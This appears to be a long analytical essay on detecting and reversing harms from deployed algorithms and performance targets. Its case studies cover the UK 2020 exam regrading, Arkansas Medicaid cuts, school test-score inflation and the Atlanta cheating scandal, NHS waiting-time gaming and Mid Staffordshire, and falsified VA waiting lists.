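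An algorithm can be switched off quickly even after years of use, as Oregon's child-welfare agency showed. From 2018, an algorithm helped the agency's hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In April 2022, the Associated Press reported on research into a similar tool in Pennsylvania, which had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation. According to Johnson and colleagues, Oregon decided to drop its tool two weeks after the story. Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use* (2022) reports that the agency told staff on 19 May that it would stop using the tool by the end of June. The story may not have been the only reason, since officials said in a report carried by the Pulitzer Center that they had long been considering changes to their investigations.

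The agency responded quickly, within two weeks, but families had lived with the tool's effects for up to four years. To the researchers' knowledge, the agency did not reopen closed investigations. The published evidence of bias concerned Pennsylvania's tool, so it couldn't show how many of Oregon's decisions were wrong, or which ones. An agency cannot undo harm without knowing whom it harmed, even if there is still time.

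### The UK exam grades of 2020

The best-measured reversal took place in Britain. In March 2020 the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers instead submitted a grade for each A-level student and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used a statistical model to adjust the grades, based partly on each school's past results, to keep them from rising too far above the previous year's. Students in England received their adjusted grades on 13 August and protested. On 17 August Ofqual withdrew the adjustments and let the teachers' grades stand.

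Two days later, UCAS, the university admissions service, received higher grades for 160,000 students in England (UCAS, 2020). About 100,000 of them already had a place at their first-choice university. Another 15,000 had been rejected by their first choice but now met its A-level conditions. By 11 September, UCAS estimated that up to 15,000 students across the UK had met the academic conditions of their first-choice offer only after the regrading. Of these, 87 percent now had a place at their first or reserve choice or at a comparable university, and fewer than 10 percent had no university place.

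This correction undid the harm for 87 percent of the students whose university places were most clearly at stake, if a place at a comparable university counts as full restoration. The share who got back exactly what they had lost is lower if any of them accepted a substitute. But some of those without a place may have failed to meet other conditions or changed their plans.

This harm was unusually easy to detect and reverse. Every student saw the result on the same day and had a teacher who knew what grade to expect. The exam boards already held the teachers' grades and could issue those instead, and the universities had not yet started teaching. A year later, the same regrading would have corrected certificates, but students would already have missed their first year at university.

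Ofqual's original remedy for disappointed students was an exam in the autumn. In a statement to Parliament, Ofqual (2020) acknowledged that schools had stayed closed for longer than expected, and that nobody had made sure students who sat the exam could still take up their university places. For many students, the exam would have come too late to undo the harm.

The regrading also caused harm. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, apologized for the distress to students and the disruption to universities, and warned that the following year's applicants would have to compete with the current year's for the same opportunities. He maintained that standardization had been sound in principle, because some teachers grade much more generously than others. Reissuing the teachers' grades raised the results of students whom the model had marked down, but brought back the inconsistency that the model was meant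 to remove. An estimate of R(t) should therefore subtract any harm that the correction does to other people.

### The algorithmic imprint

The teachers' grades were also partly a product of the algorithm. For *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), Ehsan, Singh and colleagues interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, where many schools enter students for British A-levels. They use "algorithmic imprint" to mean the effects that remain after an organization removes an algorithm, whether in the organization's data and procedures, in people's relationships, or in how individuals understand what happened to them.

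The grading model needed a ranking without ties, so the exam boards made teachers rank every student above or below every other, even when two seemed equally good. Many schools also lacked the records of past work that the boards expected, because Bangladeshi students traditionally study mostly in the last month or two before an exam. Schools hurriedly set mock exams to fill the gap, and many students copied from the published answers. When the boards removed the statistical adjustment, they went back to the grades teachers had produced under these conditions instead of asking them to grade again.

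All 33 students' grades rose or stayed the same after the correction, but every teacher told the researchers that they would have graded differently if they had not had to rank their students. Some teachers had also suffered personally. One had 83 missed calls within two hours on results day, many from angry students, and later received flowers and apologies.

The interviews took place at least about a year after the events, and the researchers introduced the idea of an imprint before asking participants to reflect on it, which may have encouraged them to find one. No one can tell how different the grades would have been without the ranking. The narrower finding is better supported, because teachers produced the ranking at the boards' request and some shared the emails that required it. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that there is no simple "undo" button for a deployed algorithm. An engineer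 can restore software from a copy saved before a change, but the boards had no grades from before the algorithm's demands began to shape them.

### A harm that nobody will pay to reverse

In January 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled and frail elderly people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Seven recipients sued a year later, saying the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A timeline in the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* shows that a judge protected those seven people on 7 February 2017, 13 months after deployment. He did not bar the algorithm for everyone else until 14 May 2018, 15 months later.

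For some kinds of missed care, the window for undoing harm to an individual is close to zero, so only prevention or a very fast order helps. A person who was not helped out of bed one morning in 2016 cannot be given that help later. The early order rested partly on a finding of "irreparable harm", the legal term for harm that a later judgment could not adequately put right. The agency disputed that finding, but the state's Supreme Court upheld the order in an opinion by Chief Justice Kemp (2017).

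The agency adopted a new rule while its appeal was pending, and the court lifted the ban, as Justice Womack explained when dismissing the appeal in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In 2019 a new eligibility system led to further cuts. Three recipients went without needed care for several months, skipping meals and missing medical treatment, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023). They settled for $460,000, including legal costs. Johnson and colleagues link this settlement to the 2016 algorithm, but Legal Aid, which represented the three, links it to the 2019 cuts.

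After an algorithm in Idaho cut people's care budgets, a settlement guaranteed them their original budgets. This restored their care from then on, but winning the settlement took the legal team 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 in expert advice.

The financial loss from past cuts is harder to classify under the definition. It is reversible in principle, because a state could calculate the value of each person's lost hours and pay them for it. But people who sue a state over lost Medicaid benefits generally cannot recover money because the state has legal immunity, as their lawyers explain in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. The three Arkansas plaintiffs got around this by suing individual officials, but most recipients will not be compensated.

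Whether the window is open depends on what "at a stated cost" means and who has agreed to pay that cost. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) distinguishes achievability, meaning that a remedy is physically, technically and legally possible, from consensus, meaning that the necessary parties accept it or someone can effectively compel them to. By analogy, a harm can have two windows. The achievable window is open while people could undo the harm if someone paid, and the funded window is open only while someone has committed to pay or a court can make them pay.

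Suppose a benefits algorithm wrongly withholds $100,000 a month. The agency could repay all of it at any time, but has set aside only $1 million for corrections. If the threshold is half of the harm, the achievable window stays open indefinitely, but the funded window closes after 20 months, when the losses pass $2 million and the fund can no longer cover half of them. If the agency had no fund and no legal liability, the funded window would never open, and the margin would be negative however quickly someone detected the harm.

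A change in the law or the budget could still fix a harm that nobody will currently pay to reverse, so calling it irreversible would be misleading. It would also let an agency make a harm irreversible just by refusing to pay. Calling the harm reversible without qualification is worse for anyone deciding whether to deploy, because it treats a refund that nobody has promised as a safeguard. That decision should rest on the funded window. The achievable window shows how much more an agency could undo if it set aside more money or accepted legal liability.

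Even a harm that can be undone at first becomes permanent for some people. Many who rely on home care are old or seriously ill, and some will die before a lawsuit ends.

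## School test targets

In the 1990s several American states began to reward and penalize schools based on their pupils' scores on a state test. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton et al., 2000) describes the Texas system. Pupils had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the scores affected the state's evaluations of teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. In January 2002 the federal No Child Left Behind Act extended this approach nationwide, requiring schools to show yearly progress toward proficiency. People wanted children to be able to read and do mathematics, and used state test scores as a proxy.

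### How scores rise without learning

A test can include only a small part of what a pupil should know. If teachers can predict which part, they can spend less time on the rest. The questions were easy to predict in Texas, where the state published them after each test and the next year's closely resembled them. Teachers can also coach pupils in the format, for example by showing them how to try each multiple-choice answer in an equation they cannot solve. Pupils learn something from both methods, but less than their higher scores would normally indicate.

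A school can also change who takes the test. If 20 pupils would average 60 points and the school leaves out two who would have scored 30, the average rises to 63.3, although no pupil has learned more. Keeping weak pupils back a year has a similar effect on the average for each grade. Staff can also give pupils the answers or correct their answer sheets afterwards.

Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed Kentucky teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to any improvement in knowledge.

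### Kentucky and Texas against the national test

The federal government runs a separate test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which works as an audit measure. A representative sample of pupils takes it, and each pupil answers only some of the questions. It produces no scores for individual pupils or schools. Teachers therefore have little reason to coach for it. Pupils may not try as hard as they would on a test that counts, but Klein and colleagues argue that this should be fairly constant and so not distort trends. However, NAEP reflects a national view of what children should learn, so a state's scores can rise faster on its own test partly because its schools teach the state curriculum well.

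Kentucky's test, KIRIS, covered much the same skills as NAEP, so scores on the two should have moved together. Between 1993 and 1994, the state's fourth graders rose from 26.4 to 33.2 on a 140-point index of five subjects (Education Week, 1994). But *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS from 1992 to 1994 while slipping slightly on NAEP. Daniel Koretz, the Harvard testing researcher who led the teacher survey, called the state gains "bogus".

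That verdict fits the first two years better than the whole decade. Education Week (1999) reported that NAEP reading scores fell in most states between 1992 and 1994, so Kentucky's slight fall is no sign that its new test was making pupils worse readers. By 1998 Kentucky was one of only five states with a significant gain since 1992. Critics pointed out that the share of pupils excluded from Kentucky's NAEP sample had risen from 3.9 percent in 1994 to 8.9 percent in 1998. Wise, a testing researcher, used the pupils' KIRIS results to estimate the effect of these exclusions and found that even in the worst case, the rise since 1994 was "clearly significant" (Education Week, 1999). Kentucky's pupils probably did become better readers, though later than the state scores suggested. The episode shows that changes in who takes an audit test can distort its results too.

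Kentucky officials were slow to doubt the state's test score gains. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) quotes an education department spokeswoman who was still "real happy with the gains over the last five years" in December 1997. A month later, a review advised lawmakers to postpone the rewards and sanctions, and the department called the review "useful and generally supportive" (Education Week, 1998). If that response counts as recognition of the problem, which is a generous reading, the detection lag was between five and six years.

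In Texas, Klein and colleagues measured gains in standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread of scores. A gain of one standard deviation takes an average pupil past about a third of all pupils. From 1994 to 1998, fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on the state test, but white pupils and pupils of color gained about equally on NAEP. In 2000, the state's education commissioner nevertheless announced that Texas had been closing the gap.

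The best evidence for defenders of accountability comes from mathematics scores. Texas fourth graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, far more than the country as a whole. Nobody was rewarded for raising NAEP scores, so these gains show real learning. However, the state test was not fully in place until halfway through the period, and eighth graders' gains in mathematics were only slightly above the national ones.

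Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation, where scores rise more on a high-stakes test than on a low-stakes one, in several states with quite different testing systems. He then compared the Texas test with the national one (NAEP) question by question. Differences in the skills and formats they covered explained fourth graders' extra gains on the state test, but not eighth graders'. The fourth graders had apparently learned the skills and formats on the state test, which covered a narrower range than NAEP. It is still unclear why the eighth graders gained more on the state test.

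Klein and colleagues published their warning more than a year before No Child Left Behind became law, so the delay was in getting officials to act. Koretz said in 2008 that state officials had often turned away researchers who asked to check whether scores were inflated. In 2011 the Institute of Education Sciences, the federal education research agency, acknowledged that accountability could inflate scores and gave Koretz's team $1.6 million to work on the problem (*Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions*, 2011). The agency could fund research but could not change the law.

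### Whether one state could see the gap

*Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the largest recent comparison, matched 628 pairs of two-year trends in state and NAEP scores. The trends cover reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8 from 2009 to 2024, excluding the pandemic years. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.045 standard deviations every two years, compared with about 0.08 in studies of the 1990s and early 2000s. The recent two-year gap is small, roughly a sixth of what a middle-school pupil normally gains in reading in a year, but it would add up if it continued. Reardon and colleagues leave its causes open. Some of it may be inflation, and some may be real progress in material that only the state tests cover.

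NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, so its two-year trends are imprecise. Their reliability is 0.49, so about half of the variation between states' measured trends reflects real differences and the rest is sampling error.

The paper's error variances make it possible to work out what a single state could see. The typical error in a two-year NAEP trend is 0.044, which gives a variance of 0.044² = 0.00194. State trends add only about 0.00008, because nearly every pupil takes the state test. The standard error of the measured gap is therefore

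√(0.00194 + 0.00008) = 0.045.

The average gap equals its standard error. A state would have to measure a gap of 0.088, almost twice the average, for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

State trends also contain linking error, which arises when a testing agency puts different years' tests on a common scale. Reardon and colleagues cite an estimate that would add between 0.002 and 0.004 to the variance of a two-year trend. The table gives the chance that a state with an average gap would get a statistically clear result, first without linking error and then with the lower value of 0.002.

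| What the state compares | True gap | Chance without linking error | Chance with linking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject and grade, over two years | 0.045 | 17% | 11% |
| Average of both subjects and grades, over two years | 0.045 | 52% | 29% |
| One subject and grade, over six years | 0.135 | 85% | 33% |

In a single cycle, a state would probably miss a gap of average size in any one subject and grade. Even if it averaged all four sets of results, and their errors were independent, it would have about an even chance of detecting the gap at best. Waiting helps because the gap grows while the NAEP error stays the same, since a six-year trend still compares just two samples. But linking error builds up with each new test. States also keep changing their tests or pass marks, which ruled out more than a third of the possible comparisons between 2009 and 2024.

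Some states have gaps much larger than the average and could detect them sooner. For the rest, the comparison works mainly at the national level, where the errors of hundreds of trends cancel out. A state official who saw no problem in one cycle of NAEP results might have read them correctly.

State scores are still useful to an auditor who knows they run high. Reardon and colleagues combined them with NAEP, adjusting for the average gap between the two sets of trends and for how loosely they agree. This reduced the typical error in estimating a state's true NAEP trend from 0.044 to 0.026.

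### Altered answers in Atlanta

*A Cheating Scandal Rocked Atlanta* (Mitchell, 2017) reports that Atlanta's school district paid bonuses to educators at schools that met their targets, and that some teachers heard "somebody's waiting for your position". Teachers and administrators cheated by showing pupils the questions in advance, signalling answers during the test, or changing answer sheets afterwards. *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes* (Sass, Apperson and Bueno, 2015) reports that the cheating may have begun as early as 2001 in some schools.

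A local newspaper gave the first public warning after noticing abnormal rises in scores. The state then counted the answers erased and changed from wrong to right on the spring 2009 test. It flagged a class if the count was more than three standard deviations above the state average, with an adjustment for class size. State monitors attended the 2010 test, and scores fell. Investigators confirmed widespread cheating in a July 2011 report, and in April 2015 a court convicted 11 educators of racketeering.

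The detection lag, from 2001 to the state's report, was about ten years, or longer if the targets were in place before the cheating began. Most of the cheating had stopped by 2010, before the official finding, but the harm to pupils continued.

To estimate that harm, Sass and colleagues first had to work out whose answers had been changed. They used erasures on the 2013 test, taken after the cheating was over, as a baseline. A pupil counted as affected if the 2009 answer sheet in any subject had more wrong-to-right changes than 95 percent of sheets had in 2013. Of 11,553 pupils in flagged classes, 7,064 met this criterion. Some of them had probably corrected their own mistakes.

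The researchers then compared affected pupils with others who had similar backgrounds and the same 2010 score. Over the next four years, the affected pupils did worse in reading and English, by the equivalent of a quarter to half a year's normal progress in middle school. In mathematics, pupils who had been in grades 1 and 2 lost ground, while those in grades 3 to 6 mostly showed no clear effect. Because the comparison starts from the 2010 scores, it leaves out any harm pupils had already suffered by then. But teachers had mostly changed the answers of weaker pupils, and if the 2010 score did not fully capture that weakness, the estimates are too large.

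A likely cause is that schools overlook children who need help when cheating gives them a false pass. *Studies: When Educators Cheat, Students Suffer* (Sparks, 2016) reports that in a second, unnamed Georgia district, pupils whose answers were altered were less likely to qualify for extra help in mathematics for one year and in reading for two.

### How many pupils the district could still help

A programme run inside Atlanta's schools could reach only pupils who were still enrolled, so their share is an upper bound on the share it could help. The actual share must be lower, because some of those pupils were already too far behind and others had lost little.

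| School year | Affected pupils still enrolled | Share | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008/09 | 7,064 | 100% | Staff alter answers on the spring test |
| 2009/10 | 6,437 | 91% | Monitors attend the spring test |
| 2010/11 | 5,810 | 82% | State report follows in July |
| 2011/12 | 5,268 | 75% | |
| 2012/13 | 4,872 | 69% | |
| 2013/14 | 4,340 | 61% | |
| Autumn 2014 | 3,728 | 53% | Convictions follow in April 2015 |

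Atlanta Public Schools named its programme Target 2021 after the year the last affected pupils were due to graduate. It drew up individual plans by January 2016 and began tutoring, counselling and other help soon afterwards. The first list had 3,075 pupils, about 44 percent of those affected. If the aim was to be able to help at least half, the reversibility window had closed within the preceding year or so, and the margin was negative even by this generous measure. If the district had started in the autumn after the state's report, it could have reached up to three-quarters of the affected pupils. Pupils were never eligible if staff had altered their answers only before 2009.

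Part of the delay was administrative. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *APS tries to aid cheating victims but impact is small* reports that the district added tutoring after the scandal but did not at first identify the affected pupils. It decided to do so only under a superintendent hired in 2014, and then had to find money and partners.

The help cost $7.5 million over its first three semesters and achieved little. In that time, participants' average grade rose from 75.7 to 76 out of 100, while a comparison group's fell from 76.7 to 76.1. Participants missed slightly more school than the comparison group, and most other results were inconclusive. 11Alive's *Failed redemption* reports that Sass found no effect on grades or attendance after five semesters. He had already warned that most of the pupils were now in high school, where it is hard for even the best programmes to have much effect.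 Some pupils and parents still valued the help, particularly with college admission tests.

The county prosecutor proposed an academy offering classes and job training for those who had left. It would have cost more than $30 million but never opened, so funded help was never available to them. The prosecutor also said that his office could not find the people the academy was meant to help.

### Whether high stakes are to blame

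Richard Phelps, a critic of Koretz and his colleagues, blames inflated test scores on lax security rather than high stakes. In the 1980s a West Virginia doctor, John Cannell, found that every state was reporting elementary-school scores above the national average. Researchers often cite this as proof that high stakes inflate scores. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps points out that all but one of the tests Cannell examined had no formal consequences for pupils or teachers. Schools bought the tests from publishers, gave them without outside supervision, and could reuse the same questions for years. The Nonpartisan Education Review, on the same side of the dispute, lists dozens of studies and concludes that coaching has only modest effects.

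Part of the disagreement is about the word "stakes". Phelps does not count a superintendent's wish to avoid embarrassment as stakes, but published scores can pressure people without any bonus or penalty. His point about security is stronger, and it fits Atlanta, where scores fell once monitors were present. Lax security may also explain some of the inflation in Texas, where teachers gave the test to their own pupils. But better security would not have stopped teachers from concentrating on the skills and formats in the state test, as Jacob's results suggest they did with the fourth graders.

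Evidence from New York also supports Phelps, but it complicates the idea that altered scores simply harm pupils. For years, teachers marked the Regents exams taken by high-school pupils at their own schools. In history, pupils were 14 times as likely to score 65, the pass mark, as 64, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate that from 2004 to 2010 teachers raised more than 40 percent of the scores that would have fallen just short. Pressure on schools and teachers did not explain the pattern. The researchers think teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing.

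The state responded quickly once the problem became public. In 2011 it stopped schools from re-marking papers just below the pass mark, which cut the manipulation by about 80 percent. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools mark the papers, and the manipulation disappeared.

Dee and colleagues compared similar pupils before and after these reforms. A raised score made a pupil 16.7 percentage points more likely to graduate, but 9.8 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma. Pupils close to dropping out probably benefited, since a diploma is useful even if one of the scores behind it was raised. Stronger pupils seem to have lost the chance to fail, relearn the basics and progress to more advanced work. The comparison cannot show whether widespread manipulation also made the diploma less valuable to everyone who held one.

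The reforms therefore hurt later pupils on the edge of dropping out, who no longer got the extra points. They also came too late for the stronger pupils who had already passed and moved on without learning the material.

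## Hospital waiting-time targets

In 2000 the British government promised to shorten waits throughout England's National Health Service (NHS), including in hospital emergency departments. By the end of 2004, every public hospital had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of its emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95 percent in November 2010. It used the time patients spent in the department as a proxy for the prompt and competent care that people wanted.

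### The sanctions behind the target

From 2001 the government also gave a yearly star rating to each NHS trust, an organization that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services. The rating combined about 50 measures, but a few key targets mattered most. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" because trusts with poor ratings were publicly shamed and their managers could lose their jobs. Hospitals later faced fines too. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that a hospital that missed the four-hour target for a week in 2011/12 had to pay about $300 for each late patient, more than twice its average income from an emergency patient. Hospitals bought software that flagged patients as they approached the limit, and most employed someone to monitor waiting times.

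Reported waits fell quickly. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. By spring 2004, 5.3 percent did, even though more people were coming. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

England was the only part of the United Kingdom to adopt star ratings, so its waits for planned hospital admissions can be compared with those elsewhere. According to official figures, almost nobody in England had been waiting for more than 12 months by March 2003. The share was 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. The English sanctions evidently changed something, but these figures cannot separate changes in patients' waits from changes in the records.

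### How trusts met the numbers

Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. It dated from 1996, but in 1999/2000 some trusts still managed only about 40 percent. After it became a key target for the star ratings in 2002/03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70 percent.

Inspectors found a spike in responses at eight minutes in some ambulance trusts' records, followed by a sudden drop. If crews record their times honestly, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. The inspectors found evidence that a third of trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening also ranged from less than 10 percent to more than 50 percent. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to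 towns, which would improve the overall figure but make rural patients wait longer.

Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours. An ambulance in that queue cannot answer another call, so the delay may harm someone who never appears in the hospital's figures. To meet a separate 12-hour limit on waits for a bed, one trust put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

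A patient survey provided an audit measure. In 2004/05 the official figures showed that 96 percent of patients left emergency departments within four hours, but only 77 percent of survey respondents said they had. Some patients may have misjudged the time or included a wait outside the department, so falsification may not explain the whole gap of 19 percentage points.

Bevan and Hood could not estimate how common gaming was, because nobody systematically audited the data and much of it came from the trusts being rated. They called this an "audit hole" and suggested that a government pleased with its results had little reason to fill it. The evidence came from occasional inquiries. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, three of them for about three years or more, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Spot checks at 41 trusts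 in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

The clearest cases of injury were at a major hospital's eye clinic. The clinic met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. A parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that 25 patients had lost their vision over two years as a result, and this was probably an undercount. The harm could not have been detected from the waiting-time figures. It was discovered because staff had filled in clinical incident forms.

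### Whether the target saved lives

Gaming shows that a target has side effects, but not whether it does more harm than good. Gruber and colleagues had no hospitals without the four-hour target for comparison, because the government had introduced it everywhere at once. They also had no systematic records of waits from before 2004. Instead, they used the target's effect on the pattern of waits. In records of 24.7 million emergency visits from April 2011 to March 2013, departures spiked sharply just before the four-hour mark.

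The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the waits shorter than 180 minutes and longer than 400 minutes, where they assumed the target had no effect. They used the curve to estimate how many patients would have left at each point in between without the target. Compared with this estimate, patients in the affected range waited 21 minutes less on average. Patients who left before the four-hour mark but would have left after it without the target waited 59 minutes less.

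Measuring the effect on deaths took another step, because patients with longer waits tend to be sicker. Suppose that without a target, 2 percent of patients who leave in the fourth hour die within 30 days, compared with 4 percent of those who leave later. The target then moves some of the later patients forward, until they make up a quarter of those leaving in the fourth hour. If faster care made no difference, the death rate in that hour would rise to

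0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 4% = 2.5%.

If the observed rate is below 2.5 percent, the target has reduced deaths. In the real data, the observed rate of death within 30 days was about 0.4 percentage points below the expected one, a reduction of 14 percent. The reduction in deaths within a year was 3 percent.

The same data also contain signs of gaming. Doctors admitted 12 percent more of these patients to a ward than they otherwise would have, but the patients received no clear increase in treatment there. Doctors seem to have made many of the extra admissions to end the recorded wait, and these admissions helped to raise total costs by about 5 percent. The extra admissions probably did not cause the fall in deaths, because the target reduced deaths by about as much when wards were fuller and it caused fewer of them. Deaths fell most for the severe conditions where the target shortened waits most,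 which suggests that patients benefited from faster care.

The estimate depends on whether the patients whom hospitals hurried through resembled those who still waited more than four hours. The two groups were similar in age and in how often they arrived by ambulance, but the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. A more important limitation is that the study compares departments under the target with imagined departments that have the same staff and software but no four-hour limit. It does not measure the full effect of introducing the target, or count people harmed by a cancelled operation or a delayed ambulance.

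Even so, this is much stronger evidence about deaths than the records of gaming, so it is hard to call the four-hour target harmful overall. A minister who abolished it on learning of the gaming might have caused more deaths. The harms that can be dated are narrower, such as unsafe care at a particular hospital or waiting lists that hid patients who needed appointments.

### Mid Staffordshire

Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust ran a hospital in Stafford, in the English Midlands. The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) found failings at almost every stage of its emergency care. Receptionists with no clinical training assessed patients on arrival because there were too few nurses. On the wards, patients missed doses of medicine, and relatives described people lying for hours in soiled sheets.

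The commission linked some of the failings directly to the four-hour target. Junior doctors came under pressure to make hasty decisions, and doctors had to leave seriously ill patients to treat people with minor ailments who were about to exceed the limit. Staff also moved patients to another area to "stop the clock", where nobody had the job of monitoring them.

The commission attributed other failings to cost cutting. In 2006/07 the trust set out to save £10 million, about 8 percent of its turnover, and eliminated more than 150 posts. It lost many nurses, although its staffing was already comparatively low. The commission concluded that the trust's top priority had become gaining foundation trust status, which brings more independence. Some failings came from poor management and had little to do with targets or savings. For instance, the general surgeons worked badly together, and the trust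 had no effective way to learn from serious incidents. Robert Francis, the barrister who led a later public inquiry, reached a similar verdict in February 2013. He partly blamed a focus on access targets, financial balance and foundation status at the expense of acceptable care.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2003 | Death rate for emergency patients is already higher than expected |
| 2006/07 | Trust cuts more than 150 posts |
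| April 2007 | A published hospital guide shows 27 percent more deaths than expected in 2005/06 |
| March 2008 | Healthcare Commission begins its investigation |
| 23 May 2008 | Commission formally demands urgent action, and the trust sets up a steering group |
| Autumn 2008 | Trust introduces a new model of emergency care |
| March 2009 | Commission publishes its report |

The trust's death rate was high before the job cuts, so the cuts can only have made an existing problem worse. The four-hour target can't be the whole explanation either, because it applied to every hospital in England, and this trust had the fourth-highest death ratio in the country for 2003 to 2006. The target probably did the most damage in departments with too few staff to meet it safely.

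The first public warning came in April 2007, and the trust's response in May 2008 is the clearest sign that the problem had been recognized. If deployment dates from the first star ratings in 2001, the detection lag was about seven years, and the death rate was high for at least five of them. The trust's staff had doubts earlier. In a 2006 survey, only 27 percent said they would be happy to receive care there, compared with 42 percent nationally. Patients complained too, but reports to the board grouped their complaints under headings such as "communication", which hid what had happened to them.

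For 13 months after the first public warning, the trust mainly blamed the figures on faulty recording of diagnoses. This explanation had some basis, because its records were poor and the expected number of deaths depends on them. Bevan and Hood had compared such death rates to tin openers, since the rates prompt an inquiry but do not provide an answer. The commission had to ask detailed questions, consider local people's complaints and visit the department to settle the matter.

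Correction was slow and partial. The trust gained 46 qualified nurses between January 2008 and the report, but inspectors still found unacceptable care in September 2008. On 3 March 2009 Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts, used its legal powers to install new leaders. That December the Care Quality Commission (2009), which had replaced the Healthcare Commission, said the trust was improving but needed to do so faster.

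Nobody knows how many patients died because of poor care. A widely repeated estimate, which appears in Irwin Mitchell's *Healthcare Commission criticises standards*, is that between 400 and 1,200 more people died over three years than expected. The commission's summary does not include that estimate, but reports that deaths among adult emergency patients were 27 to 45 percent above the expected level from 2005/06 to 2007/08, and that chance was unlikely to explain this. The excess is not a count of avoidable deaths, because some of it may come from poor records or differences between patients, and it cannot show which patients would have lived. In an earlier inquiry, in 2010, Francis concluded that it would be unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths from the figures.

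### Veterans' waiting lists in the United States

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs one of the country's largest health systems. In fiscal year 2011, it aimed to see patients within 14 days of the "desired date", the date they or their doctor wanted. It reported meeting this target for 94 percent of primary care appointments and 95 percent of specialist appointments. But *VA Health Care* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found the reported waits unreliable.

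The weakness was that the scheduler entered the desired date. Suppose a veteran calls on 1 March hoping to see a doctor at once, and the first free appointment is on 30 April. The wait is 60 days, but if the scheduler enters 30 April as the desired date, the computer records a wait of zero.

Auditors had warned about the records for years. IAVA, an organization for veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan, counted eighteen reports that the VA's inspector general issued on scheduling problems between 2005 and 2014. One of them, *Audit of the Veterans Health Administration's Outpatient Waiting Times*, checked 700 appointments that the VA had recorded as meeting its earlier 30-day limit. Medical records and other evidence supported the claim for only 75 percent of them.

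The Phoenix VA hospital system attracted national attention in 2014 after a retired doctor, Samuel Foote, and other staff raised the alarm. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) found about 1,400 veterans on the official electronic waiting list for primary care and more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it. Of 79 employees involved in scheduling, 30 said they had entered wrong desired dates, and 11 said they had "fixed" waits longer than 14 days or been told to. From a sample of appointments, the inspectors estimated that only 13 percent of new primary care patients in fiscal year 2013 were seen within 14 days of booking. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be from 5 to 22 percent.

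| Date | Warning or response |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | Inspector general makes eight recommendations |
| September 2007 | Inspector general finds that the VA has not fully carried out five of them |
| April 2010 | A senior VA official issues a memo titled "Inappropriate Scheduling Practices" |
| January 2012 | Regional director reports that Phoenix is breaking scheduling rules |
| December 2012 | GAO calls reported waits unreliable, and the VA accepts its recommendations |
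| May 2013 | Regional director issues a second critical report on Phoenix, and a VA official waives that year's requirement for hospitals to certify that they follow the rules |
| 28 May 2014 | Inspector general publishes interim findings on Phoenix |
| By August 2014 | Acting VA secretary removes the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts |

The date of recognition depends on what officials had to recognize. The 2010 memo shows that a senior official knew about improper scheduling months before fiscal year 2011 began, so most of the delay in dealing with the false records came after the problem was known. If recognition means accepting that the 14-day goal was contributing to serious harm, the best date is late May 2014, more than three and a half years after that fiscal year began. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the VA secretary, Eric Shinseki, resigned two days after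 the interim findings.

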